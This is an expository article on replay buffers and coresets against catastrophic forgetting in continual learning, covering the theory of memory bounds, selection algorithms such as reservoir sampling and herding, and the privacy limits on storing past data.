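# Coresets and Stored Past Data Against Forgetting in Machine Learning, and the Privacy Rules That Limit Them

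## Forgetting, replay and stored examples

In continual learning, one model learns from data that arrives in stages, without retraining on everything seen so far. The central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained only on the latest data tends to lose, quickly and sharply, what it learned from earlier data. The simplest defence is to keep some earlier examples and mix them into later training. Researchers call this replay, or rehearsal, and they call the stored examples a memory buffer. A buffer that represents all the old data may also be called a coreset. Many of the examples worth keeping are photographs, messages or medical records of real people, and in the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits which of these can be kept.

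*Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) places the field between two naive approaches. The first, training only on new data, makes the model forget. The second, retraining on all data, old and new, whenever more arrives, is common in companies but takes a lot of computation and memory. Replay lies between the two. It is the same as training only on new data when the buffer is empty, and close to full retraining when the buffer holds all past data.

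### Why new training overwrites old

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the network's error on a batch of examples with a loss function, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step of this method, called gradient descent, uses only the examples in the batch. If the network also uses those weights for an earlier task, training on a new task will probably move them away from the values that worked for the earlier one.

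Forgetting can occur in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both weights start at 0. Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and correct output 2. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach (1, 1), where the model gets A exactly right. Task B also has one example, with input (1, 0) and correct output 0. Because the second input is zero, training on B lowers $w_1$ from 1 to 0 but doesn't change $w_2$. With weights (0, 1), the model gets B right, but its output on A has dropped from 2 to 1.

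The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks, but training on B could not find them because B's example carries no information about $w_2$. If the model instead alternates between fitting A and fitting B, the error left on A halves with every round and the weights converge to (0, 2). Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, observe the same thing in full-sized networks. A network that forgets the first of two tasks when it trains on them in sequence can learn both when the training interleaves them, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

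In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that training a neural network on new material can quickly erase what it learned before. Researchers in the 1980s knew that new training would disturb old knowledge, but they expected the damage to be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes McCloskey and Cohen's experiment. A network first learned the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9), then trained on the 17 that involve a two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five passes, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Roger Ratcliff reported similar results in 1990 for several types of network. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic"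 because people in comparable memory experiments forget gradually.

The early experiments used a strict test, however, which counted an answer as forgotten if any output unit strayed too far from its target. Later researchers found that a network that failed this test could often relearn the old material very fast, so some of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. That was not true of every case, and a model in use has to answer correctly without relearning the material first. French also explains why the damage can be so abrupt. The two-weight model has a smooth loss, but in a real network a small change to the weights can wreck earlier learning.

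Freezing a model's weights would prevent all forgetting, but the model would then learn nothing new. The tension between keeping what a model knew (stability) and learning from new data (plasticity) has been called the stability-plasticity dilemma since Stephen Grossberg's work in 1982. Many early remedies were designed to make different inputs use different parts of the network. Another idea from the 1990s was to rehearse old data, and the usual reference for it is a 1995 paper by Anthony Robins. Attempts to do this without stored data are about as old as rehearsal itself. Robins also tried "pseudorehearsal", which feeds random patterns to the old network and trains the new one to reproduce its outputs. This worked reasonably well on simple problems.

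### Replay, step by step

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, give the procedure in its barest form, which they call experience replay. Every training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch $B$ of new examples (ten at a time in their experiments).
2. Draw a second batch $B_M$, of the same size, at random from the buffer $M$.
3. Add the losses on the two batches and take one gradient step to lower the sum.
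4. Update the buffer: decide which of the new examples go in, and which stored ones make room for them.

The loss in the third step is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|B_M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_M} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, $y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong one. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much past data counts relative to new data, and is 1 in the plain version. In the two-weight model, storing A's one example in the buffer would be enough for training on B to reach (0, 2).

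A buffer holds only a sample of the old data, and the model trains on that sample repeatedly. In one experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues, the buffer held up to 85 photographs, while each new task brought 2,500 images that the model saw once. With ten replayed images per step, the model goes through a full buffer about 29 times per task. This repetition improved accuracy on unseen test images from the old tasks, although one would expect the model to memorise the 85 pictures and forget the rest of the old data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* suggests that small amounts of replay can suffice because learning something new is harder than retaining it, which may partly explain the result.

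### Whether the model knows the task

How bad forgetting looks depends heavily on what the test asks. Split MNIST, a common toy problem, divides images of the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In task-incremental learning the model is told at test time which task an image belongs to, so it only has to decide between, say, a 0 and a 1. In class-incremental learning it gets the image alone and must choose among all the digits seen so far. Formally, the model learns a function from input and task to label in the task-incremental case, and from the input alone to task and label together in the class-incremental case. (There is also domain-incremental learning, where the possible answers stay the same and the circumstances change, as when a car learns to drive in snow.)

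In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) ran the same methods under each setting on Split MNIST and CIFAR-100. They divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks. The figures are test accuracies at the end of training, in percent.

| Method | MNIST, task-incremental | MNIST, class-incremental | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
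|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 84.3 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per class | 99.0 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| A separate small network per task | 99.6 | n/a | 76.8 | n/a |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

The 19.9% suggests that the model remembered only the last two digits it learned, since getting those right and everything else wrong would score about 20%. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) saw this pattern directly in *iCaRL*, where a network trained on CIFAR-100 without any defence against forgetting gave every test image a label from the last batch of classes.

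Class-incremental learning is so much harder because the model has to tell apart classes that never appear together in training. If the 1s come in the first task and the 2s in the second, no batch of new data contains both, so learning to separate them never lowers the loss. Replay trains the model on stored 1s alongside new 2s. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that some such comparison between classes, during either training or classification, may be unavoidable. Two well-known methods that store no examples, and instead penalise changes to important weights, scored within about 1.5 points of the network with no protection against forgetting in both class-incremental columns.

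The task-incremental columns provide weaker support for storing past data. If the model is always told which task it faces, it can be split into a separate small network for each task, so learning a new task doesn't overwrite earlier ones. On these two benchmarks, this approach did as well as replay or slightly better, without storing any past examples. The argument for keeping old data rests mostly on the class-incremental setting, and a result reported without its setting is hard to interpret.

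### Accuracy and forgetting

Two measures recur throughout the literature. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on the test set of task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. For $T$ tasks, the final average accuracy is

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

The usual forgetting measure comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. It takes the best accuracy the model ever had on each earlier task, subtracts the accuracy it has at the end, and averages the differences:

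$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j\le l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\Big)$$

Take a model with these (invented) results on three tasks:

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 88% | | |
| After training on task 2 | 90% | 94% | |
| After training on task 3 | 60% | 80% | 94% |

The final average accuracy, from the last row, is (60 + 80 + 94) / 3 = 78%. Task 1 peaked at 90% and ended at 60%, a loss of 30 points, and task 2 lost 14, so average forgetting is 22 points. Task 1's accuracy had risen slightly while the model trained on task 2. An older measure, which starts from the accuracy right after a task's own training, would exclude that gain and give task 1 a loss of 28 points.

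Some papers, including *iCaRL*, report a third number, the average of the accuracies after each stage. With tasks of equal size, the model in the table scores 88%, 92% and 78% after the three stages, so its average is 86%. The same model can therefore be listed at 86% in one paper and at 78%, its accuracy after the last stage, in another.

Neither accuracy nor forgetting is enough alone. Suppose one model scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one, and another model does the reverse. Both average 50%. The forgetting measure separates them, but it gives a perfect score to the model that failed to learn the new task. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues therefore added a measure called intransigence, which is the newest-task accuracy of a reference model with access to all the data minus that of the continual learner. Forgetting measures lost stability, and intransigence measures lost plasticity.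 In class-incremental tests, part of the measured forgetting comes from the task getting harder, because a model chooses among two classes after the first task and perhaps a hundred after the last.

### What a coreset is, and how small a buffer is

Strictly, a coreset is a subset of the data, usually with a weight on each example, whose loss is guaranteed to stay within a stated margin of the loss on the full data for any values of the model's parameters. Continual learning researchers often use the word more loosely, for a buffer of carefully chosen examples or for the contents of any buffer.

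The two senses differ in aim as well as in rigour. A strict coreset reproduces the loss on data that already exists. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal replay buffer as the subset, among all those of the permitted size, that leaves the model best at the old tasks after it has trained on the next one. Every practical selection rule is a substitute for this ideal, because nobody can compute it. The buffer must be chosen before the next task arrives, most of the old data is already gone, and testing each candidate would mean training the model again.

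CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, 500 for each class. *iCaRL* stored at most 2,000 of them (called exemplars), or 4% of the data. Because this total is fixed, each class's share shrinks as new classes arrive, from 200 images after the first ten classes to 20 after all hundred. In other experiments on the same dataset, a "small buffer" can mean very different amounts. The 85-slot buffer of Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues amounts to one image per class, or 0.2%, while van de Ven and colleagues' comparison stores 100 per class, or 20%.

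Nearly all researchers in the field accept some limit of this kind. Verwimp and colleagues reviewed 77 continual learning papers from four large conferences in 2022 and 2023 and found that all but three restricted the number of stored examples. Most stored no raw examples. The limit is partly built into the definition of the problem, since a learner that is allowed to keep everything can simply retrain. Researchers also usually cite storage and privacy, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) do in *Class-Incremental Learning*.

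One argument against storing old examples is that memory is limited, especially on small devices that have to learn locally, while new data may keep arriving indefinitely. Another is that old examples may be personal data, which an organisation may have no right to keep or which its users would not want it to keep. Verwimp and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that sent pictures from inside people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling and further training.

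## Theory: how much past data a learner must keep

A buffer of 2,000 images can replace a dataset of 50,000 only if training on the buffer has nearly the same effect as training on the full dataset. Coreset theory expresses this condition as an inequality and, for simple models, provides a method for meeting it. Other theorists have looked for the minimum memory that any continual learner would need to succeed.

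### The coreset guarantee

Let $P$ be the full data and $\ell(p,\theta)\ge 0$ the loss on example $p$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Write $L(P,\theta)$ for the total loss on $P$. A coreset is a subset $C$ of $P$, with a weight $u(p)\ge 0$ on each example, such that for every $\theta$ in a given class of models

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(P,\theta)\;\le\;\sum_{p\in C}u(p)\,\ell(p,\theta)\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,L(P,\theta)$$

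*k-Means Clustering of Lines for Big Data* (2019) gives the definition in this form. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weighted loss on the coreset is never more than 10% away from the loss on the full data. The words "for every" matter most, because they let a learner train on $C$ without knowing in advance where training will lead. Let $\theta_C$ be the model with the lowest weighted loss on the coreset and $\theta^*$ the one with the lowest loss on all the data. Applying the inequality twice gives

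$$L(P,\theta_C)\le\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,L(P,\theta^*)$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, then, the loss of the model trained on the coreset alone is at most 22% above the best possible.

Uniform sampling doesn't reliably produce such a set when a few examples matter a lot. Suppose 999 points lie at 0 on a line and one lies at 1, and the model is a single location $z$ whose loss is its total distance to the points. At $z=0$, the lone point contributes the entire loss. A uniform sample of 100 points misses it about 90% of the time, and the estimated loss at $z=0$ is then 0.

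Sensitivity sampling draws important points more often. In its treatment of clustering, *New Frameworks for Offline and Streaming Coreset Constructions* (2016) defines the sensitivity of a point as the largest share of the total loss that the point can have under any model:

$$s(p)=\max_\theta\frac{\ell(p,\theta)}{\sum_{q\in P}\ell(q,\theta)}$$

The lone point has sensitivity 1. Each of the other 999 points contributes at most 1/999 of the loss, so the total sensitivity is 2. In each of $m$ draws, the method picks point $p$ with probability $s(p)/2$ and gives it weight $2/(m\,s(p))$. In 100 draws, the lone point comes up about 50 times with weight 0.02, for a total weight of about 1. The other points come up about 50 times with weight 19.98, for a total of about 999. The weighted sample therefore has about the same make-up as the full data, and it almost never misses the lone point.

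The sample size needed grows with the total sensitivity and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, but barely with the amount of data. For clustering around $k$ centres, the total sensitivity is at most proportional to $k$, however many points there are. For the mean of points in $d$ dimensions, *Introduction to Coresets* (2021) gives a sample size that does not depend on the number of points. It is of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is the chance of failure.

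A continual learner never has all the data at once, but it can build a coreset in stages with merge-and-reduce. It reduces each arriving block of data to a coreset and deletes the block. Once it holds two coresets, it takes their union, which is a coreset for both blocks together, and reduces the union to half its size, as *Introduction to Core-sets* (2020) describes. It combines pairs of merged coresets in the same way, and so on up a tree, like carrying in binary addition. After 1,024 blocks, the data has gone through ten rounds of merging, and the learner has never had to hold much more than one coreset per level of the tree.

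Every reduction adds some error. At 1% per level, the error after ten levels is $1.01^{10} - 1$, or about 10.5%, so a longer stream needs more accurate and therefore larger coresets. The extra size grows only with powers of the logarithm of the stream's length. According to *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026), the method works even when whoever supplies the data can watch the algorithm's output and choose the next items to mislead it. For clustering and similar problems, the method is close to a perfect replay buffer.

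### Why the guarantee is too strong for neural networks

The size of a sampled coreset also depends on how flexible the models are. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Large neural networks have a high VC dimension and high total sensitivity.

The sensitivity alone is enough to break the guarantee. A network large enough to memorise its training data can fit every example but one and get that one wrong. If the subset leaves that example out, the estimated loss is zero however the remaining examples are weighted, but the true loss is not. This holds for every example, so the only coreset valid for all settings of the network's parameters is the full data set. The two-weight model from the previous section behaves this way. With weights (0, 1) it fits task B exactly and misses task A's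 answer by 1, while with (1, 1) it fits A and misses B, so a coreset for the two tasks has to contain both examples.

A small subset for a neural network therefore requires a weaker guarantee. One option is to allow a fixed additive error instead of a percentage error, since a percentage of a near-zero loss allows almost no error. Another is to limit the guarantee to models that training is likely to reach. Practical selection methods, including bilevel coresets, give up the guarantee for every model.

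### What 740 random examples can do

For a single model whose parameters no longer change, a small random sample is enough. Suppose each example's loss lies between 0 and 1, as it does if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let $L$ be the model's average loss on all the old data and $\hat L$ its average on $m$ examples drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance of a large error:

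$$\Pr\big(|\hat L-L|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when $\varepsilon=0.05$. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times0.05^2}=\frac{3.689}{0.005}\approx 738$$

About 740 examples will do, whether the old data holds 50,000 images or 50 billion. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many.

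Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model chosen independently of the sample. Replay trains the model on the sampled examples, so the inequality can't show that a buffer of 740 examples is enough. For example, a model that memorised the 740 stored answers and got everything else wrong would have a loss of 0 on the buffer and 1 on the rest.

The usual fix is to require the estimate to hold for every model that training might produce. With $K$ candidate models, the required sample becomes $\ln(2K/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so it would need about 4.4 billion examples. This bound is far too pessimistic, since networks generalise from far fewer examples, but it shows that the earlier figure of 740 can't be relied on once training begins.

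Networks do overfit their buffers. The experiments in *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) suggest that replay keeps a network within the low-loss region it found on the old task, but that the network drifts towards the edge of the region where loss on the buffer is low, which harms its accuracy on unseen data. This is compatible with Chaudhry and colleagues' finding that repeated training on 85 photographs improved test accuracy, because a network can overfit its buffer and still do much better than one without a buffer.

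### Lower bounds on memory

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved that some sequences of tasks leave no room for economy. Their learner sees $k$ tasks one after another. It may draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, but once it moves on, only its memory remains. At the end it must produce a single function that errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each task's data. The setting is generous in one respect, because some model in the class fits all tasks perfectly (theorists call this the realisable case). For suitable classes of models with VC dimension proportional to $d$, on data that takes $b$ bits per example, any learner that succeeds 99% of the time needs memory of order

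$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}\ \text{bits}$$

Since one example takes $b$ bits, this is equivalent to storing $kd/\varepsilon$ examples. For ten tasks with $d=100$ and a permitted error of 1%, that is 100,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to learn one such task, so the learner can do little better than store a separate training set for each task.

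In the proof, the learner's memory is a message passed between three people. Alice runs the learner on the first $k$ tasks and hands its memory to Bob. Bob runs the learner on one more task and hands the updated memory to Charlie, who must label a test point. In the simplest version, each of Alice's tasks has $d$ slots, and each slot holds one secret item, drawn from $kd$ possibilities and labelled 1. Bob's task returns to one of Alice's $k$ tasks. For each slot in that task, he holds half of the other possibilities, all labelled 0. Charlie receives either the secret item from one of these slots or one of Bob's items for the same slot, and must tell which it is.

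Alice doesn't know which slot Charlie will face, so a short message from her can carry almost no information about any one slot. Charlie then depends on Bob, who has to describe a set with about $kd/2$ members. One of the two messages must therefore have a length proportional to $kd$. Chen and colleagues obtain the factor $b$ with a more elaborate version, in which Alice's secrets are lines in a finite grid.

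A learner that can return to earlier tasks needs much less memory. Boosting combines several weak models and gives more weight to the examples they get wrong. An algorithm based on boosting that makes $c$ passes over the whole sequence replaces the factor $k/\varepsilon$ with about $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}$. In the example above, six passes would reduce 1,000 to 10, ignoring smaller factors. Chen and colleagues mention robots and self-driving cars, which visit similar places repeatedly. An organisation that has deleted its old records cannot make a second pass.

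### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, set a stricter standard. They choose a criterion for having learned a task, such as an average loss below some limit, so each task has a set of parameters that satisfy it. A continual learner is optimal if, for any sequence of tasks from some permitted collection, its parameters after each task lie in the sets of all tasks so far.

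Such a learner must keep track of which solutions still satisfy past tasks, because a later task could require any of them. In the two-weight model, the satisfactory weights for task A are all those with $w_1+w_2=2$. Task B then requires $w_1=0$, which leaves only (0, 2), but a different second task could have required $w_1=5$ and left only (5, −3). A learner that remembers only its current solution, (1, 1), cannot be ready for both. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an optimal learner must be able to recover at least one representative of every group of equally good solutions that past tasks have not ruled out, a requirement they call perfect memory.

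A learner can remember every solution to a task without keeping all of the task's data. From task A, it needs to keep only the equation $w_1+w_2=2$, even if A had a thousand examples that all led to this equation. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, show how to store the exact set of shared solutions for linear regression in memory that doesn't grow as tasks accumulate. For a model with $d$ weights, however, this can take on the order of $d^2$ numbers, about as much as $d$ stored examples. Nobody knows how to write down the full set of solutions for a deep network.

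Finding parameters that satisfy all tasks is also at least as hard as deciding whether the tasks' sets of solutions overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this decision is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their illustration, a linear model whose error on each example must stay below a limit, is doubtful. Each limit amounts to linear inequalities in the weights, and linear programming can efficiently decide whether these inequalities have a common solution. Neural networks have much more complicated sets of solutions, so the conclusion may well hold for them. But it would be about the worst case, and Chen and colleagues point out that deep learning has repeatedly succeeded at problems that theory had classed as intractable.

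Peng and colleagues avoid the hardness by assuming that one model solves all tasks. At each new task, their ideal learner considers only models that are already optimal for every earlier task, so it never forgets. If two tasks have no solution in common, the assumption is false, and the learner keeps the solutions of the first task without learning the second.

Knoblauch and colleagues think their theorem explains why methods that store examples tend to beat methods that only penalise changes to weights. A buffer is an approximate record of which solutions remain acceptable. Their explanation is plausible, but a theorem about perfect memory is weak evidence about how a poor approximation performs, and a small buffer is sometimes worse than none.

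### When replay increases forgetting

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with more weights than examples. The data has no noise, one set of weights solves all tasks, and storing enough examples would remove forgetting altogether. Training moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the current data.

The construction uses three examples. Take $x_1=(1,0,0)$ with answer 0, $x_2=(1,1,1)$ with answer 2, and $x_3=(0,0,1)$ with answer 0. (These numbers are simpler than the ones in the proof.) The weights (0, 2, 0) fit all three examples. The first nine tasks contain only $x_1$, the tenth contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the last contains only $x_3$. Starting from zero weights, the model reaches (0, 1, 1) after the tenth task and fits everything so far. The result of the last task depends on what the model replays. Forgetting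 here is the squared error on each earlier task, averaged over the ten.

| Replayed in the last task | Final weights | Squared error on $x_1$ | Squared error on $x_2$ | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| $x_2$ | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, training on $x_3$ causes errors only on $x_2$, because $x_1$ has nothing in common with $x_3$. Replaying $x_2$ corrects that error but changes the first weight, which causes errors on $x_1$, an example in all ten earlier tasks. As the number of such tasks grows, average forgetting falls towards zero without replay but stays at 0.25 when the buffer holds only $x_2$, even though $x_2$ is the example that the model forgets without replay.

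Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also found pairs of tasks for which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, not just when the choice is unlucky. Each task leaves some directions in the space of weights undetermined, and forgetting depends on the angle between the two tasks' undetermined directions. Forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees and small when the directions nearly coincide, as they do in these pairs. Replay determines some of the second task's undetermined directions, and the remaining ones lie at a slightly larger angle to the first task's, so forgetting grows. If the smallest angle is above 45 degrees before replay, replay cannot increase forgetting on average over the possible true solutions.

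The same effect occurred outside linear models, in small neural networks. On the constructed tasks, a network with one hidden layer forgot more with a few replayed examples and less with many. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues then ran a class-incremental test on handwritten digits. When the network learned 0 against 1 and then 6 against 7, replay always helped. When it learned 0 against 6 and then 1 against 7, replaying a couple of images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. Almost any practical system would store more images than were needed to avoid the harm in this test.

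### What the generalisation bounds predict

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model does on unseen data than on its training data. Peng and colleagues' bound for replay assumes random buffers and a model that is optimal for all tasks. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, it covers a model trained on the buffer itself. Each old task adds an error term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of its stored examples, so quadrupling the buffer roughly halves the term. For the term to be small, the buffer needs many more than $n\log n$ examples, where $n$ is the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, $n\log n$ is about 14 million examples per task, while all of CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images. The bound sensibly predicts that larger buffers reduce error, but its numbers are useless for choosing a buffer size.

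Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, replace the number of weights with the amount of information that the trained model carries about its data. For a buffer of $B$ examples and $n$ new ones, their bound on the gap between training and test loss is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{B+n}}$$

where $I$ is that information. The denominator favours large buffers. But $I$ also grows with the buffer, and Wen and colleagues prove that it grows fast enough for the bound to be tightest with a single stored example. They present this as support for replaying a few examples and not everything. That doesn't follow, because the bound limits the *gap* and not the test loss itself. A model that ignores its data entirely has no gap and is useless.

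*Drift and Dependence* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the gap into two parts. Drift arises because a few stored examples represent a whole population, and dependence arises because the model trains on the same examples repeatedly. A random buffer is an unbiased sample of the old task at the level of raw images. But the network's internal features have adapted to those particular images, so the stored examples' representations in the deeper layers are no longer typical of the task. Storing more examples is the natural remedy for drift, but dependence comes from how the algorithm reuses them, so on this account two systems with equally large buffers can generalise quite differently.

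Exact formulas exist only for linear models. *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning under Varying Model Capacities* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) derives errors on new and old tasks as functions of buffer size for random Gaussian data. With noisy data, the error on the newest task rises sharply as the number of examples approaches the number of weights, because the model then has just enough freedom to fit the noise. In the paper's calculation with 3,000 weights and 1,000 new examples per task, storing old examples helps up to about 1,000, then starts to hurt.

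Some of their other formulas are harder to accept. They imply that forgetting doesn't depend on the buffer when examples outnumber weights. Yet an ordinary least-squares fit to equal and plentiful amounts of old and new data lands about halfway between the two tasks' solutions, closer to the old one than a fit to new data alone. Their measurements with deep networks are more convincing on one point, that larger buffers reduce plasticity. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs that they split into 20 tasks, the error on the newest task was 1.01 without replay and 1.05, 1.12 and 1.27 with buffers of 5%, 10% and 50%.

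Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, find that the timing of replay matters as well as its amount. In their linear model, mixing old examples with new ones works best when tasks are similar. When tasks are dissimilar, learning the new task first and then revisiting the old ones in turn works better. A hybrid of the two also beat ordinary replay in their tests with deep networks. Their formulas predict that forgetting vanishes as the number of weights grows without limit, because a fixed number of examples then determines an ever smaller part of the solution and the learner has little to forget.

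### Which results apply to real networks

Hoeffding's calculation applies to any network, as long as its user keeps the 740 examples out of training and uses them only to measure how much a finished model has forgotten. Any network that can memorise its data also has no small coreset that works for every setting of its parameters. Replay from a small coreset therefore lacks that guarantee, but it can still be useful because it needs to work only for the models that training actually reaches.

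Chen and colleagues' lower bound applies to neural networks too, but only on the artificial classes of tasks they built for the proof. Natural tasks may share enough structure to need much less memory. The bound also counts every bit the learner carries forward, including its own weights, so a large network could in principle meet it without storing any past examples. The theorem therefore does not prove that an organisation must retain raw data. Knoblauch and colleagues' requirement of perfect memory applies to a learner that must never fail on any permitted sequence of tasks, a standard that no deployed network meets or needs to meet.

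Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove by counterexample that replay can hurt, and they also observe this in an experiment with digits. How often it happens with large networks and ordinary buffers is unknown. The Gaussian regression formulas of He, Deng and their colleagues apply only to the models they were derived for. None of this theory gives a usable buffer size for a particular network, so practitioners rely on measurements of accuracy at different memory sizes.

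## Algorithms for choosing and storing examples

A learner with a fixed amount of memory has to choose which examples to keep and in what form. The selection rules that need the least computation use only a count of the examples seen so far. Others use the labels, the network's internal features, its gradients, or the result of training on a candidate subset. Using this extra information takes more computation each time the learner updates the buffer.

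### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of a stream whose length nobody knows in advance. With $k$ slots in the buffer, it works as follows:

1. Store the first $k$ examples.
2. When example number $j$ arrives, draw a random whole number $M$ from 1 to $j$.
3. If $M$ is at most $k$, put the new example in slot $M$ and discard the old one. Otherwise discard the new example.

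At every moment, each example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. Example $j$ enters with probability $k/j$. Suppose that each of the earlier examples was in the buffer with probability $k/(j-1)$ before $j$ arrived. A stored example loses its place only if $M$ equals its slot number, which happens with probability $1/j$. The probability that an earlier example is still there afterwards is therefore

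$$\frac{k}{j-1}\times\frac{j-1}{j}=\frac{k}{j}$$

which is also the new example's probability. Since all of the first $k$ examples are in the buffer at the start, the argument carries over to every later step.

Reservoir sampling generates one random number per example. In *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), Jeffrey Vitter measured only about 160 microseconds per item on a minicomputer of the time, and he devised faster versions that randomly draw the number of items to skip. The method also needs no signal that one task has ended and another has begun.

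Reservoir sampling gives the buffer, on average, the same class proportions as the stream, so rare classes can disappear from it. If a class makes up 1% of a long stream, a buffer of 100 examples contains none from that class with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Even if the stream has 100 equally common classes, a buffer of that size would on average have no examples of about 37 of them. Chaudhry and colleagues observed that reservoir sampling removed all examples of some early classes from the buffer as more tasks arrived.

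Class labels can be used to guarantee each class a place in the buffer. A ring buffer reserves the same number of slots for every class and fills them with the latest examples of that class. However, the number of classes must be known in advance, and the slots for future classes stay empty until those classes arrive. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid that uses reservoir sampling until some class has too few stored examples and then switches to a ring buffer. *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Hayes, Kafle and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that inserts every new example and, once the buffer is full, deletes a random one from the class with the most stored examples.

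### Herding

Even with 20 slots per class, a random draw can by bad luck give an unrepresentative picture of the class. Herding tries to prevent this with the network's features, the list of numbers that the layers before the last one compute from an image. In iCaRL, Rebuffi and colleagues choose exemplars so that their average feature vector stays close to the average for the whole class. If $\varphi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ and $\mu$ is the class average, the $k$-th exemplar is

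$$p_k=\arg\min_{x}\Big\|\mu-\frac{1}{k}\Big[\varphi(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\varphi(p_j)\Big]\Big\|$$

For example, a class might have four examples, each with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1, 2 and 9, so the class mean is 3. This example leaves out iCaRL's step of scaling every feature vector to length one. The table shows what the mean of all the picks would be after each possible next pick.

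| Pick | If 0 is next | If 1 is next | If 2 is next | If 9 is next | Closest to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | | 5.5 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | | | 4 | 9 |
| Fourth | 3 | | | | 0 |

The order is 2, 1, 9, 0. The example at 9 is the least typical of the four, but it comes third because the first two picks are below the mean and adding 9 brings the average of the picks closer to it.

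Papers use "herding" to mean different methods. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) describes a simpler version that ranks examples by their own distance from the class mean, which gives the order 2, 1, 0, 9. A buffer of three examples would then have a mean of 1, compared with 4 under iCaRL's rule. iCaRL's pseudocode also allows the same image to be chosen twice, and following it literally would mean choosing 2 again at the second step. The table follows *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), which describes each pick as a new example.

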